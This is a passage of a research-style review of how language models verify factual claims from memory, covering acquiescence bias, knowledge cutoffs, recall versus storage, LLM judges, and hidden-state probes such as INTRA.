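The bias towards yes isn't universal. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five older models on questions about legal texts. In English, the models gave 31% to 203% more negative answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clause is valid, than to neutral ones, such as whether it is valid or void. Four of the five also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, so they seem to have favoured the word itself over any position. However, the prompts included the texts, so the test relied little on the models' memory.

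Models also tend to reject claims about people absent from their training data. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on claims about invented people. Without a supporting news report, no model accepted more than 1% of the false claims. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) found that LLM judges also reject true claims of this kind when they come without a source.

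A model is unlikely to remember old lottery numbers either, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false statement in 40% of the lottery cases. Perhaps exact numbers attached to a real date look like a genuine record. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations suggest that it was guessing where the question came from. In one, it accepted the numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts often match real data, and in the other it rejected them as a likely test of hallucination.

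### Four ways to be at the edge

A claim can lie at the edge of a model's knowledge for any of four reasons, each of which leads to different errors: the fact is rare, it became true after the training cutoff, a newer fact has replaced it, or checking the claim means combining several facts.

A rare fact appears only occasionally in the training data. Verdicts on one example, the 2013 basketball scores, were much better than chance but often wrong. The subject's rarity matters even when a model checks its own statements. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models detected a larger share of their hallucinations when they had more knowledge of the subject.

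A model's weights contain no information about a fact that became true after the training cutoff. If the subject is also new, a verifier without search can judge only whether the claim sounds plausible. If the fact replaces something the model learned, the model is likely to reject it. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how strongly a claim contradicted what three small models had learned. This measure separated lies about known facts from true claims about new subjects fairly well (AUROC 0.78 to 0.83), but not from true updates to known facts (0.53, close to chance), because a true update also contradicts the old answer.

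A superseded fact is one that used to be true, and whether a model accepts it can depend on the model's training cutoff. A model trained on data up to 2020 would accept the claim that Angela Merkel is Chancellor of Germany, because no successor appears in its data. Data up to 2023 describes both Merkel and her successor, Olaf Scholz, as chancellor, so a model trained on it may accept either claim.

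Models handle old changes better than recent ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on facts that had been reversed. All were nearly perfect on long-settled reversals, but accuracy on recent ones fell to 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may also have been harder. Models also have trouble with subtle changes. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), outdated content persisted in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a medical recommendation had changed, but in only 3.0% where new guidance had been added.

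Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart, to look for traces of superseded facts in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models whether a song held a given rank in a given week when it had actually held that rank up to five weeks earlier or later. The models' odds of correctly rejecting such a claim were roughly 40% lower than for a claim about a random top-ten song. Errors were most common when the song had held the rank just one week earlier or later.

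This is weaker evidence for a multi-verse state than the experiment with invented facts. A new number one doesn't make it false that another song was number one the week before. The models could have known roughly when a song was popular but not the exact week, which would also explain why Gemini confused later weeks about as often as earlier ones. GPT-5.4 confused earlier weeks more often, as expected if old answers linger.

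The fourth kind of claim combines facts that the model may know separately, as in the Vivaldi question. Davidson and colleagues left such claims out, but *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested them with questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It used only questions for which the model could state every fact separately. Without writing out their reasoning, models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of questions that combined two facts, and at most 12% of those that combined four or more. When the prompt supplied the facts, the models answered every two-fact question correctly. According to studies reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), part of the problem is that a model can retrieve the linking fact (here, that Steven Spielberg directed the film) but fail to use it in later layers.

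Verifiers have the same trouble combining facts. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a prompt listing every connection in a network of 50 to 60 points and asked whether one point was exactly a given number of steps from another. The models were right 93% to 100% of the time for one step, but only 49% to 56% for three, which is about chance. Since the prompt contained all the connections, the models failed at combining facts rather than remembering them. Written reasoning lets a verifier take one fact at a time, but a single mistake can still make the verdict wrong, as when the naive verifier placed the Ponte Vecchio in Venice.

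### Unstored or only hard to recall

When a model can't produce a fact, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored but hard to retrieve. A verifier that relies on the model's memory has a chance of checking a claim about that fact only if the fact is stored.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate storage from recall using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they left out the article and asked two questions in the fact's original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

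By these tests, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning. Rare facts were stored almost as often as common ones but were much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. Of those stored facts, it could recall 63.3% from the least-read pages and 84.6% from the most-read. Reverse questions were generally harder than direct ones when the models had to produce an answer, but no harder when they could choose from a list.

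The test probably exaggerates the contrast. A model counts as having stored a fact if it succeeds at either task with the article's help, and the article may make the answer easier to guess. It counts as recalling the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. Training data is also likely to cover Wikipedia facts better than most old basketball scores, so a larger share of the scores may be missing altogether.

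A small hint can bring out an answer that a model otherwise gets wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. Some of these corrections may be good guesses, since the hint gives away part of the answer. But the models continued a correct start more confidently than a wrong start that was equally probable beforehand, which suggests that they recognised the correct one. A verifier gets a much larger hint because the claim it checks contains the whole answer.

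Reasoning can also help. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of facts they apparently hadn't stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. One is that reasoning gives the model more computation. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, gave 26.2% accuracy on a set of hard factual questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The other is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, although a model that invents a related fact is more likely to give a wrong final answer.

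Davidson and colleagues found that reasoning effort made no difference to recall in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, but they compared low effort with medium effort. The other two studies found these gains by comparing reasoning with no reasoning. A little reasoning may recover most of what more reasoning would, which would explain the apparent conflict.

Training can make stored facts easier to reach. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning improves their recall. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write down missing links between facts before a second model answered the question. An LLM-based evaluation found that more than half of these links contained knowledge that direct questions had not brought out.

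## Naive generative verifiers: a verdict from memory

The simplest factuality verifier is a prompt. Anyone who has pasted a sentence into a chatbot with web search off and asked "Is this right?" has used a naive generative verifier.

Research prompts are only a little more elaborate. Huang and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert fact-checker and require an explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar prompt for single claims and lets the model answer "Unknown". The explanation usually comes first so that it can influence the verdict.

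### Why the reasons add no knowledge

Writing out reasons can help a model retrieve a fact its weights already contain, but it can't supply a fact that isn't there. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses the data-processing inequality to make this kind of argument about LLM judges. This theorem of information theory states that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else.

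For a naive verifier, let T be whether the claim is true, X the text of the claim, W the model's weights, R the written reasons and V the verdict. The model computes R and V from X and W alone, so

I(T; R, V) ≤ I(T; X, W)

Here I(A; B), the mutual information, measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The randomness in text generation doesn't help, because it is unrelated to the claim. If half the claims in a test are true, and neither their wording nor the weights contain any information about which, the verifier will be right about half the time, however much it writes.

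The inequality doesn't limit how convincing the reasons sound. A model has seen many explanations in training and can write one for a guess as easily as for a fact it learned. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, wrongly credited a quotation to Winston Churchill. With web search, it found contrary evidence and rejected the attribution.

A verifier without evidence may also approve an answer because nothing in the text looks wrong. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages, but replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When the researchers also gave it the passages, it cited the range of $100 to $300 per square foot in the first one.

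Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on claims that were supposed to follow from a document. The judges performed about equally well, though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The test measures faithfulness, and general knowledge is of limited use for guessing what a particular document contains, so having the document would probably make less difference for well-known facts.

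### Accuracy without evidence

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) compared verifiers with and without evidence on 500 real claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset built from the work of professional fact-checkers. Each claim has one of four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The paper's own system, also called ClaimCheck, searches the web, summarises what it finds and then gives a verdict.

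| Verifier | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | none | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | none | 53.2% |
| Always answering "refuted" | none | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | web search | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o | web search | 74.6% |
| ClaimCheck with Qwen3-4B | web search | 76.4% |

All three models did worse from memory than a verifier that calls every claim refuted. They may still have known something about the claims. "Not enough evidence" is a natural answer for a model given no evidence, but it is the right label for only 7% of the claims, so cautious answers would have lowered the models' accuracy a lot.

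ClaimCheck gives Qwen3-4B evidence from the web and also has it reason at length at every stage, so evidence alone doesn't explain the 24-point gap between Qwen3-4B inside ClaimCheck and Qwen3-4B on its own. When Putta and colleagues turned this reasoning off on a sample of 100 claims, accuracy fell from 75% to 54%, even though the system still searched the web. The evidence seems to have helped this small model little unless the model could also reason about it.

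The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven, because ClaimCheck could only use pages published before each claim, while GPT-4o's search had no date limit and often found the fact-check that supplied the correct label. The scores from memory may be too high as well. AVeriTeC dates from 2023, so the models could have seen some of the fact-checks in training.

Newer models may judge answers better from memory, at least on popular questions. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader called FactForm for short answers to trivia and search-engine questions. FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise it checks the answer against a note of facts retrieved from Wikipedia, and it mostly falls back on the judge model's own knowledge only if the note is inconclusive.

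With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, removing the notes raised FactForm's balanced error (the average of its error on correct and on incorrect answers) only from 0.077 to 0.087, still below the 0.112 of the best grader that relied on references alone. The structured form that the judge fills in accounts for part of this lead, but the model's memory apparently made up for many of the missing notes. The added error came mainly from correct answers missing from the reference lists, which FactForm rejected more often without notes.

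### Claims from after the training cutoff

Memory is least useful for events after a model's training data end. Yang and colleagues had seven models judge claims from before 2024 and from 2025. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect verdicts, 0 for random guessing) and the share of claims the model answered with "Unknown".

| Model | Correlation, before 2024 | Correlation, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
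|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.471 | 0.291 | 5.59% | 9.00% |
| GPT-4o | 0.405 | −0.022 | 7.53% | 29.00% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.396 | 0.085 | 8.30% | 19.25% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 0.377 | 0.183 | 6.87% | 13.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.360 | −0.066 | 8.30% | 29.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.332 | 0.003 | 10.81% | 29.25% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.296 | 0.040 | 11.12% | 20.50% |

On the 2025 claims, five of the seven models did about as well as guessing. The "Unknown" rates for these claims are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a set of 400. With a set that size, correlations within about 0.1 of zero could easily be chance. All the models answered "Unknown" more often on the 2025 claims, but each did so for less than a third of them.

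Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Moonshot-V1 still did better than chance. Claude came out in February 2025, so it can't have learned about most of that year's events in training. Perhaps some of the claims repeated old rumours, or were written in a style that suggested they were false. Yang and colleagues noticed that Moonshot-V1 tended to label emotionally charged statements as rumours without any evidence. This habit can raise a verifier's score on fact-checkers' claims, since false rumours are often sensational, but the verifier would miss a false claim written in neutral language.

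Besides the training cutoff, the two groups probably differ in subject matter. The benchmark mixes general knowledge with rumours and news events, and the models had more trouble with news. GPT-4o, for example, answered "Unknown" to 4% of the general-knowledge claims and 32% of those about events. If the 2025 group contains more news, as seems likely, some of the drop would have happened without a cutoff.

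Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o web search, and its F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 64.5% to 83.8%. But to save money, they reran only the claims it had got wrong. This inflates the gain, because search could correct mistakes but not introduce new ones. The more reliable figure is that GPT-4o corrected 53% of its errors with search.

Models released since then have later cutoffs, which moves the problem to later events without removing it.

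### Generous grading without a reference

The same procedure is common in benchmarking, where an LLM judge grades another model's answers without a reference answer. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this in three languages and found that judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of a judge's correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings. Where human grades were available, the new decisions generally agreed with them.

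Judges also give generous ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate single responses drawn from 5,000 prompts. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most responses look strong in isolation. The judges were rating overall quality rather than truth, but a factuality judge that doesn't know the correct answer is in much the same position. It can check whether a response is clear, relevant and consistent, but wrong responses from language models usually have those qualities too.

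The bias towards yes described in the previous section probably contributes as well. But judges without evidence can also be too harsh. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, wrongly flagged most of the real references in *HALLMARK*. Perhaps models tend to reject an exact title, author list and year that they can't recall, but accept a fluent answer to an ordinary question. A developer therefore has to measure the bias on the relevant kind of claim before correcting for it. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend doing this with a sample of answers that have references before relying on the judge without them.

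### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

A verifier's written reasons are useful to a reader only if its verdict follows from them. Huang and colleagues print the full output of a naive generative verifier that had to rank three answers to the question "roman god of the underworld also called orcus or pluto?" The answers were Pluto, Hades, and a sentence naming Dis Pater. The human annotators ranked Dis Pater first, Pluto second, and Hades, who is Greek, last. They preferred Dis Pater because it is the Roman name that the question doesn't already give.

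The verifier's explanation reverses the human order. It calls Hades the most accurate answer while describing him as a Greek god, and it faults "Pluto" for not specifying the god's Greek origin. It first accepts Dis Pater as correct but wordy, then concludes that Hades is best, Pluto second and Dis Pater incorrect. But the verdict on the next line ranks Dis Pater first, Pluto second and Hades last, the same as the human order.

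The verifier wrongly favours Hades, as Huang and colleagues say, but only in its explanation. The benchmark scores only the verdict, which has a perfect Kendall's tau of 1. The order in the explanation would score −1, the worst possible, and a person who read it would come away with the wrong answer.

The verifier may have copied its verdict on the underworld question from the prompt, which includes a sample verdict to show the required format. The sample ranks Answer 3 first, Answer 1 second and Answer 2 last. The verifier gave exactly this order for both the underworld question and the Vivaldi question, where it put the Ponte Vecchio first. Its explanation supported the order for the Vivaldi question, so copying isn't needed to account for that verdict, but nothing in its explanation for the underworld question supports the order.

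The naive generative verifiers can't usually have copied the sample verdict. The correct answer was Answer 3 in one case and Answer 1 in the other, so its position evidently varied. A verifier that always copied the sample would put the best answer first about a third of the time, but these verifiers did so on about 70% of single-fact questions. Still, the case shows that a correct verdict doesn't prove the verifier knew the fact. It is also an exception to the finding in *Cherry-pick Override* that the explanation settles the verdict before the model writes the verdict. Developers could catch such cases by having a program or a second model compare the explanation's conclusion with the verdict, and could vary the sample verdict to expose copying.

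### Supplying the answer

Putting the correct answer in the prompt as a reference doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge may still rely on its memory when the two conflict. Lee and colleagues also looked at when this happens in the swapped-reference experiment described earlier.

Each question had two references, the original and a wrong replacement, and two sentence-length answers, one matching each reference. A judge that follows the reference it is given should accept the matching answer and reject the other, even when the reference is wrong. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as one person's name in place of another's. Others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5, which the researchers kept only if all thirteen judges in the study considered them wrong.

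On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, and plausible ones cut it from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost only about two points with random replacements. Size didn't help Qwen-2.5. With random replacements, the 7B model scored 57.2% and the much larger 72B model scored 35.1%.

An accuracy of 49.8% looks like coin-tossing, but GPT-4o's verdicts were far from random. Separate results for the two kinds of answer, again for random replacements on SciQ, show what the judges did:

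| Judge | Accepted the answer matching the swapped reference | Rejected the originally correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's memory. Llama more often graded by memory alone, accepting the originally correct answer 58% of the time even though it contradicted the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B made the opposite mistake to the ordinary version. It accepted almost every answer that matched the reference but also most of the originally correct ones, so its overall accuracy was only a few points higher. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen-3-30B much more, from 49.3% to 85.2%.

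The conflict was worst where the judges' memories were strongest. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with either very famous or obscure ones, ranking fame by Wikipedia page views. The famous replacements hurt every judge's performance more. A judge has enough knowledge of Dwayne Johnson to reject the claim that he played the Elephant Man, but may have none that contradicts the same claim about an unknown name. The judges also followed the reference more readily on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about permanent ones. So a reference works best where a judge's own knowledge is limited, which is also where the judge most needs it.

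Prompting helped only partly. On SciQ with random replacements, the swap lowered GPT-4o's score by 48.7 points under the standard prompt. The loss was 34.1 points with an explicit instruction to rely solely on the reference, 49.2 with worked examples, and 66.2 when the prompt asked for reasons before the verdict. But asking for reasons reduced the loss for plausible replacements on all four datasets, and for random ones on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions.

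To find out why writing reasons could make verdicts worse, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which it had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. In all 50, the judge relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference had been changed from Shere Khan to the actor Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was wrong and that the answer "Bing Russell" repeated the mistake, so it marked the answer incorrect.

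That verdict violates the instructions, but it is factually correct. Mowgli's enemy is Shere Khan, and a judge with no memory of the book would have approved a false answer. Whether overriding a reference is a fault depends on how good the references are, and real ones have gaps. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that one dataset marks incorrect are factually correct. On 26 such answers from their development data, LLM judges that saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A judge needs some way to detect a bad reference, and retrieved facts are safer for this than memory, which may itself be out of date.

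### Where memory is enough

A naive verifier can match one with evidence on well-covered facts. Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to verify claims from nine datasets with and without retrieved text. They scored how well it separated true claims from false ones using the area under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 100. Retrieval changed the score by one point on five of the nine datasets, including one of claims about cities, where the model scored 96 from memory and 95 with retrieval. On the other four, it scored 11 to 22 points lower from memory than with retrieval. These include PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects (63 against 78), and the multilingual X-Fact (51 against 73).

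Memory can also be better than bad evidence, because a naive verifier can't be misled by a poor search. In Guan and colleagues' 2023 study, ChatGPT judged 82.0% of FEVER claims correctly with no evidence, 94.4% with the right passage and 61.5% with ten random passages from Wikipedia. Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect in a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, when it answered questions rather than verified claims. Its accuracy was 44.6% with no supporting material and 20.4% with irrelevant material.

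It is also fast and cheap, since it needs only one model call and no search. ClaimCheck, which does search, took 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre chip, though Putta and colleagues report about one second for GPT-4o with OpenAI's own search tool. The difference in price may matter more. Feng and colleagues' figures work out to about $3,400 per million answers for FactForm, which retrieves facts and runs the judge twice, compared with $800 for an LLM judge that only compares answers with references.

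A developer could save money by using memory for well-covered claims and searching only for the others, but the verifier's abstentions are a poor guide to which claims need a search. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 71% of the 2025 claims in *RealFactBench* and answered "Unknown" to the rest, even though its correlation with the truth was about zero.

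## Naive discriminative verifiers: a score from memory

A naive discriminative verifier also relies on parametric knowledge, but it produces a score instead of a written verdict. As a language model processes a claim, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. A small trained classifier computes the score from these hidden states. The hope is that the hidden states contain information about the claim that the model doesn't use when it generates an answer.

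The score still can't add knowledge that the verifier lacks, but the verifier now also draws on the labelled examples used to train its classifier. These examples teach the classifier to read the model's knowledge. They can also teach it to rely on spurious cues, which are features that correlate with falsehood in a dataset without making a claim false. If most false claims in the training set are long, for example, the classifier may learn to rate long claims as less likely to be true. Huang and colleagues describe dependence on such cues as the main weakness of this family.

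### Scoring layers and probes

One way to build such a verifier is to train a scoring layer. For each pair of a better and a worse answer, the training loss that Huang and colleagues use, leaving out the search notes that DiVA's scoring layer also reads, is

L = max(0, m − (f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻)))

Here x is the question, y⁺ the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, f the score and m the margin. If the margin is 1 and the better and worse answers score 2.0 and 1.4, the gap is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Training pushes the scores apart until the gap reaches the margin. On FGVeriBench, the naive discriminative verifier did better than prompting the same model for a verdict on some measures and worse on others.

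A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden states, without changing the model itself. The best-known probe for truth is SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. Later studies implement it differently, so their results for "SAPLMA" aren't strictly comparable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim et al., 2025) follows the original in using a three-layer neural network, while Vazhentsev and colleagues use a linear classifier on layer 16. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses logistic regression on the last token and chooses the layer by cross-validation.

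Probes need access to hidden states, which companies don't offer for closed models such as GPT-5. A developer can instead run the closed model's text through an open model and probe the open model's hidden states.

### How INTRA works

INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment) is a probe that Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed in March 2026. It gives the language model the instruction "Generate true statement", followed by a single claim as if it were the model's own reply. INTRA then computes a score in three steps.

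The first step combines the hidden states of the claim's tokens into one vector per layer. If h_l(y_i) is the hidden state of token i at layer l, the combined vector is a weighted average:

h_l(y) = Σ_i α_{l,i} h_l(y_i), with α_{l,i} = exp(θᵀh_l(y_i)) / Σ_k exp(θᵀh_l(y_k))

INTRA learns a vector θ that assigns each token a relevance number, and the exponentials turn these numbers into weights that sum to 1. For three tokens with relevance 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. The probe can therefore give more weight to the informative words of a claim, wherever they appear. Many earlier probes used only the last token or weighted every token equally.

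In the second step, a linear classifier gives each layer's own estimate that the claim is true:

p_l = σ(Wᵀh_l(y))

W is a set of learned weights, and σ is the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The third step adds up the estimates from the middle layers:

INTRA(y) = Σ_l β_l q(p_l) + b

The function q, quantile normalisation, puts the layers' estimates on a common scale by replacing each one with the value of the same rank on that scale. Without it, 0.6 might be one layer's highest score and another layer's average. A linear regression learns the weights β_l and the constant b from a second part of the training data, which the layer classifiers weren't trained on. Otherwise, a layer whose classifier had memorised its training examples could get too much weight.

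A linear regression can produce scores below 0 or above 1, and the main metrics Vazhentsev and colleagues report test only whether true claims rank above false ones. A developer who needs probabilities would have to check calibration separately.

INTRA's performance depends a good deal on which layers it uses. It uses layers 11 to 22 of Llama 3.1-8B's 32 layers, which gave an average AUROC of 0.777 over nine datasets, compared with 0.653 for the first layers, 0.680 for the last and 0.744 for layer 16 alone. Layers 13 to 19 did slightly better than the chosen range, at 0.779.

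### INTRA's results

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small models. They trained the probes on claims from PopQA only, with different subjects and question templates in the training and test parts. The other eight datasets therefore show whether a probe works on claims unlike those it learned from. For comparison, they prompted the same models to explain themselves briefly and answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", both from memory and with five search results. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1-8B:

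| Claims | INTRA | Written verdict | Written verdict with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (source of the training data) | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Wild Hallucinations (subjects not in Wikipedia) | 0.735 | 0.738 | 0.710 |
| UHead (popular subjects) | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| Cities | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Companies | 0.930 | 0.895 | 0.890 |
| CounterFact (simple facts) | 0.791 | 0.754 | 0.743 |
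| Common Claims | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.733 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checkers' claims) | 0.667 | 0.629 | 0.744 |
| X-Fact (fact-checkers' claims, 25 languages) | 0.571 | 0.519 | 0.733 |
| **Average** | **0.777** | **0.747** | **0.777** |

INTRA matches the written verdict with search on average, but only because of PopQA. Over the other eight datasets, INTRA averages 0.762, the written verdict 0.749 and the written verdict with search 0.783. Search helped only on the two datasets from fact-checkers, where INTRA did poorly.

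INTRA compares less well with the alternatives on the other two models. It averaged 0.728 with Ministral-8B and 0.695 with Phi-4-mini, against 0.782 and 0.765 for written verdicts with search. With Ministral, the written verdict from memory beat INTRA outside PopQA, by 0.730 to 0.711. With Phi-4-mini, three simpler probes beat it, although two of them did badly with Ministral. A prompt to the much larger GPT-4.1, also without search, averaged 0.840, so using a model with more stored knowledge seems to help more than reading a small model's hidden states.

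The comparison may even favor the probes unfairly. When a verifier returns only "TRUE" or "FALSE", its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Using the model's probability of "TRUE" as the score would probably have separated true claims from false ones better.

INTRA led in all five popularity groups of PopQA's subjects, including the most obscure, while the plain probability of the claim's text worked badly for obscure subjects. However, PopQA also supplied the training claims. On Wild Hallucinations, the other test of rare facts, INTRA and the written verdict scored about the same.

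INTRA's clearest advantage is speed. With Ministral on a data-centre chip, it took 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for a written verdict and 950 with search. At that speed, a developer could score every sentence a chatbot writes.

The benchmark also shows that testing on one dataset can be misleading, because a probe can score well there without having found a general sign of truth. A simple probe, Mass Mean, finds the average hidden state of true claims and of false claims, then scores new claims by their position along the line between the two. With Llama, it reached 0.999 on Cities, a dataset from the paper that introduced the probe, but only 0.563 on Wild Hallucinations and 0.574 on UHead.

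### Familiarity and truth

If a model knows nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston, it may guess that she was born in Portland. It may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training data so often mention the two together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call the Portland answer an unassociated hallucination and the Chicago answer an associated one. Both are errors, but the Chicago answer draws on something the model learned. (The paper's example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught law there but studied elsewhere, so the example seems to be an associated error too.)

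To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had models complete short prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They then blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another, so that information about the person could not reach the point where the model predicts the answer. If the prediction hardly changes, the model wasn't relying on the person's name. They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token before blocking (P) and after it (Q):

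JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 if blocking changes nothing and grows with the difference. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for the model's correct answers.

LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. The cut-off is fairly strict, since many correct answers must fall below their own average, and the unassociated group probably includes some answers that relied on the name, but less heavily. Associated hallucinations also behaved like correct answers when the researchers disturbed the hidden states directly, so the split doesn't depend only on the attention test.

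They then trained separate detectors to tell each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The AUROC scores for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

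The page views contain no information about the answer, yet they predict unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do. Much of a probe's success could therefore come from detecting whether the model has learned anything about the person. Even the best probe is weak on associated hallucinations. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 87% and 7.5% for unassociated hallucinations.

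Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of errors about obscure people but 29% of errors about famous ones. For the least-viewed people, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated hallucinations and 5% were correct. For the most-viewed, the shares were 34%, 14% and 52%.

A probe can therefore flag a claim about an unknown subject, yet miss a false claim about a famous one. The flag may also reflect only the model's lack of knowledge. If the model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston, a true claim about her birthplace could get the same low score as a false one.

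The study is narrow: it tested short completions by two small models on four facts about people (father, mother, spouse and date of birth). The models wrote the answers themselves, so every associated hallucination was an error the model had produced instead of the correct answer. A verifier usually reads claims written by someone else. If a model would have answered "Honolulu", its activations may differ when it reads "Chicago", and a probe might detect the difference.

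Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than a familiar subject. The Cities dataset has one true and one false statement for each city, and CounterFact pairs a true version of each fact with a false one. Each subject therefore appears equally often in true and false claims, so recognizing it doesn't help to tell them apart. INTRA still scored 0.990 on Cities and 0.791 on CounterFact, so it must have used the connection between the subject and the rest of the claim.

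But a claim can link two strongly associated things and still be false. The statement that Zürich is in Peru is false and also links two places that rarely appear together, so a probe that measured only the strength of association would reject it for the wrong reason. A harder test would use false claims with strong associations, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, directly varied the strength of the association between surnames and personal attributes. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. The surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. Surnames had no predictive value at ρ = 0 but nearly always gave the right answer at ρ = 0.9. A model trained on the ρ = 0.9 data therefore confidently applies the pattern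 to people it has never seen, including the exceptions.

They trained small models on these profiles and tested several ways to detect false answers, including linear probes. Detection became much worse as ρ rose, and most methods failed when ρ reached 0.9. A 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on ordinary text showed the same decline.

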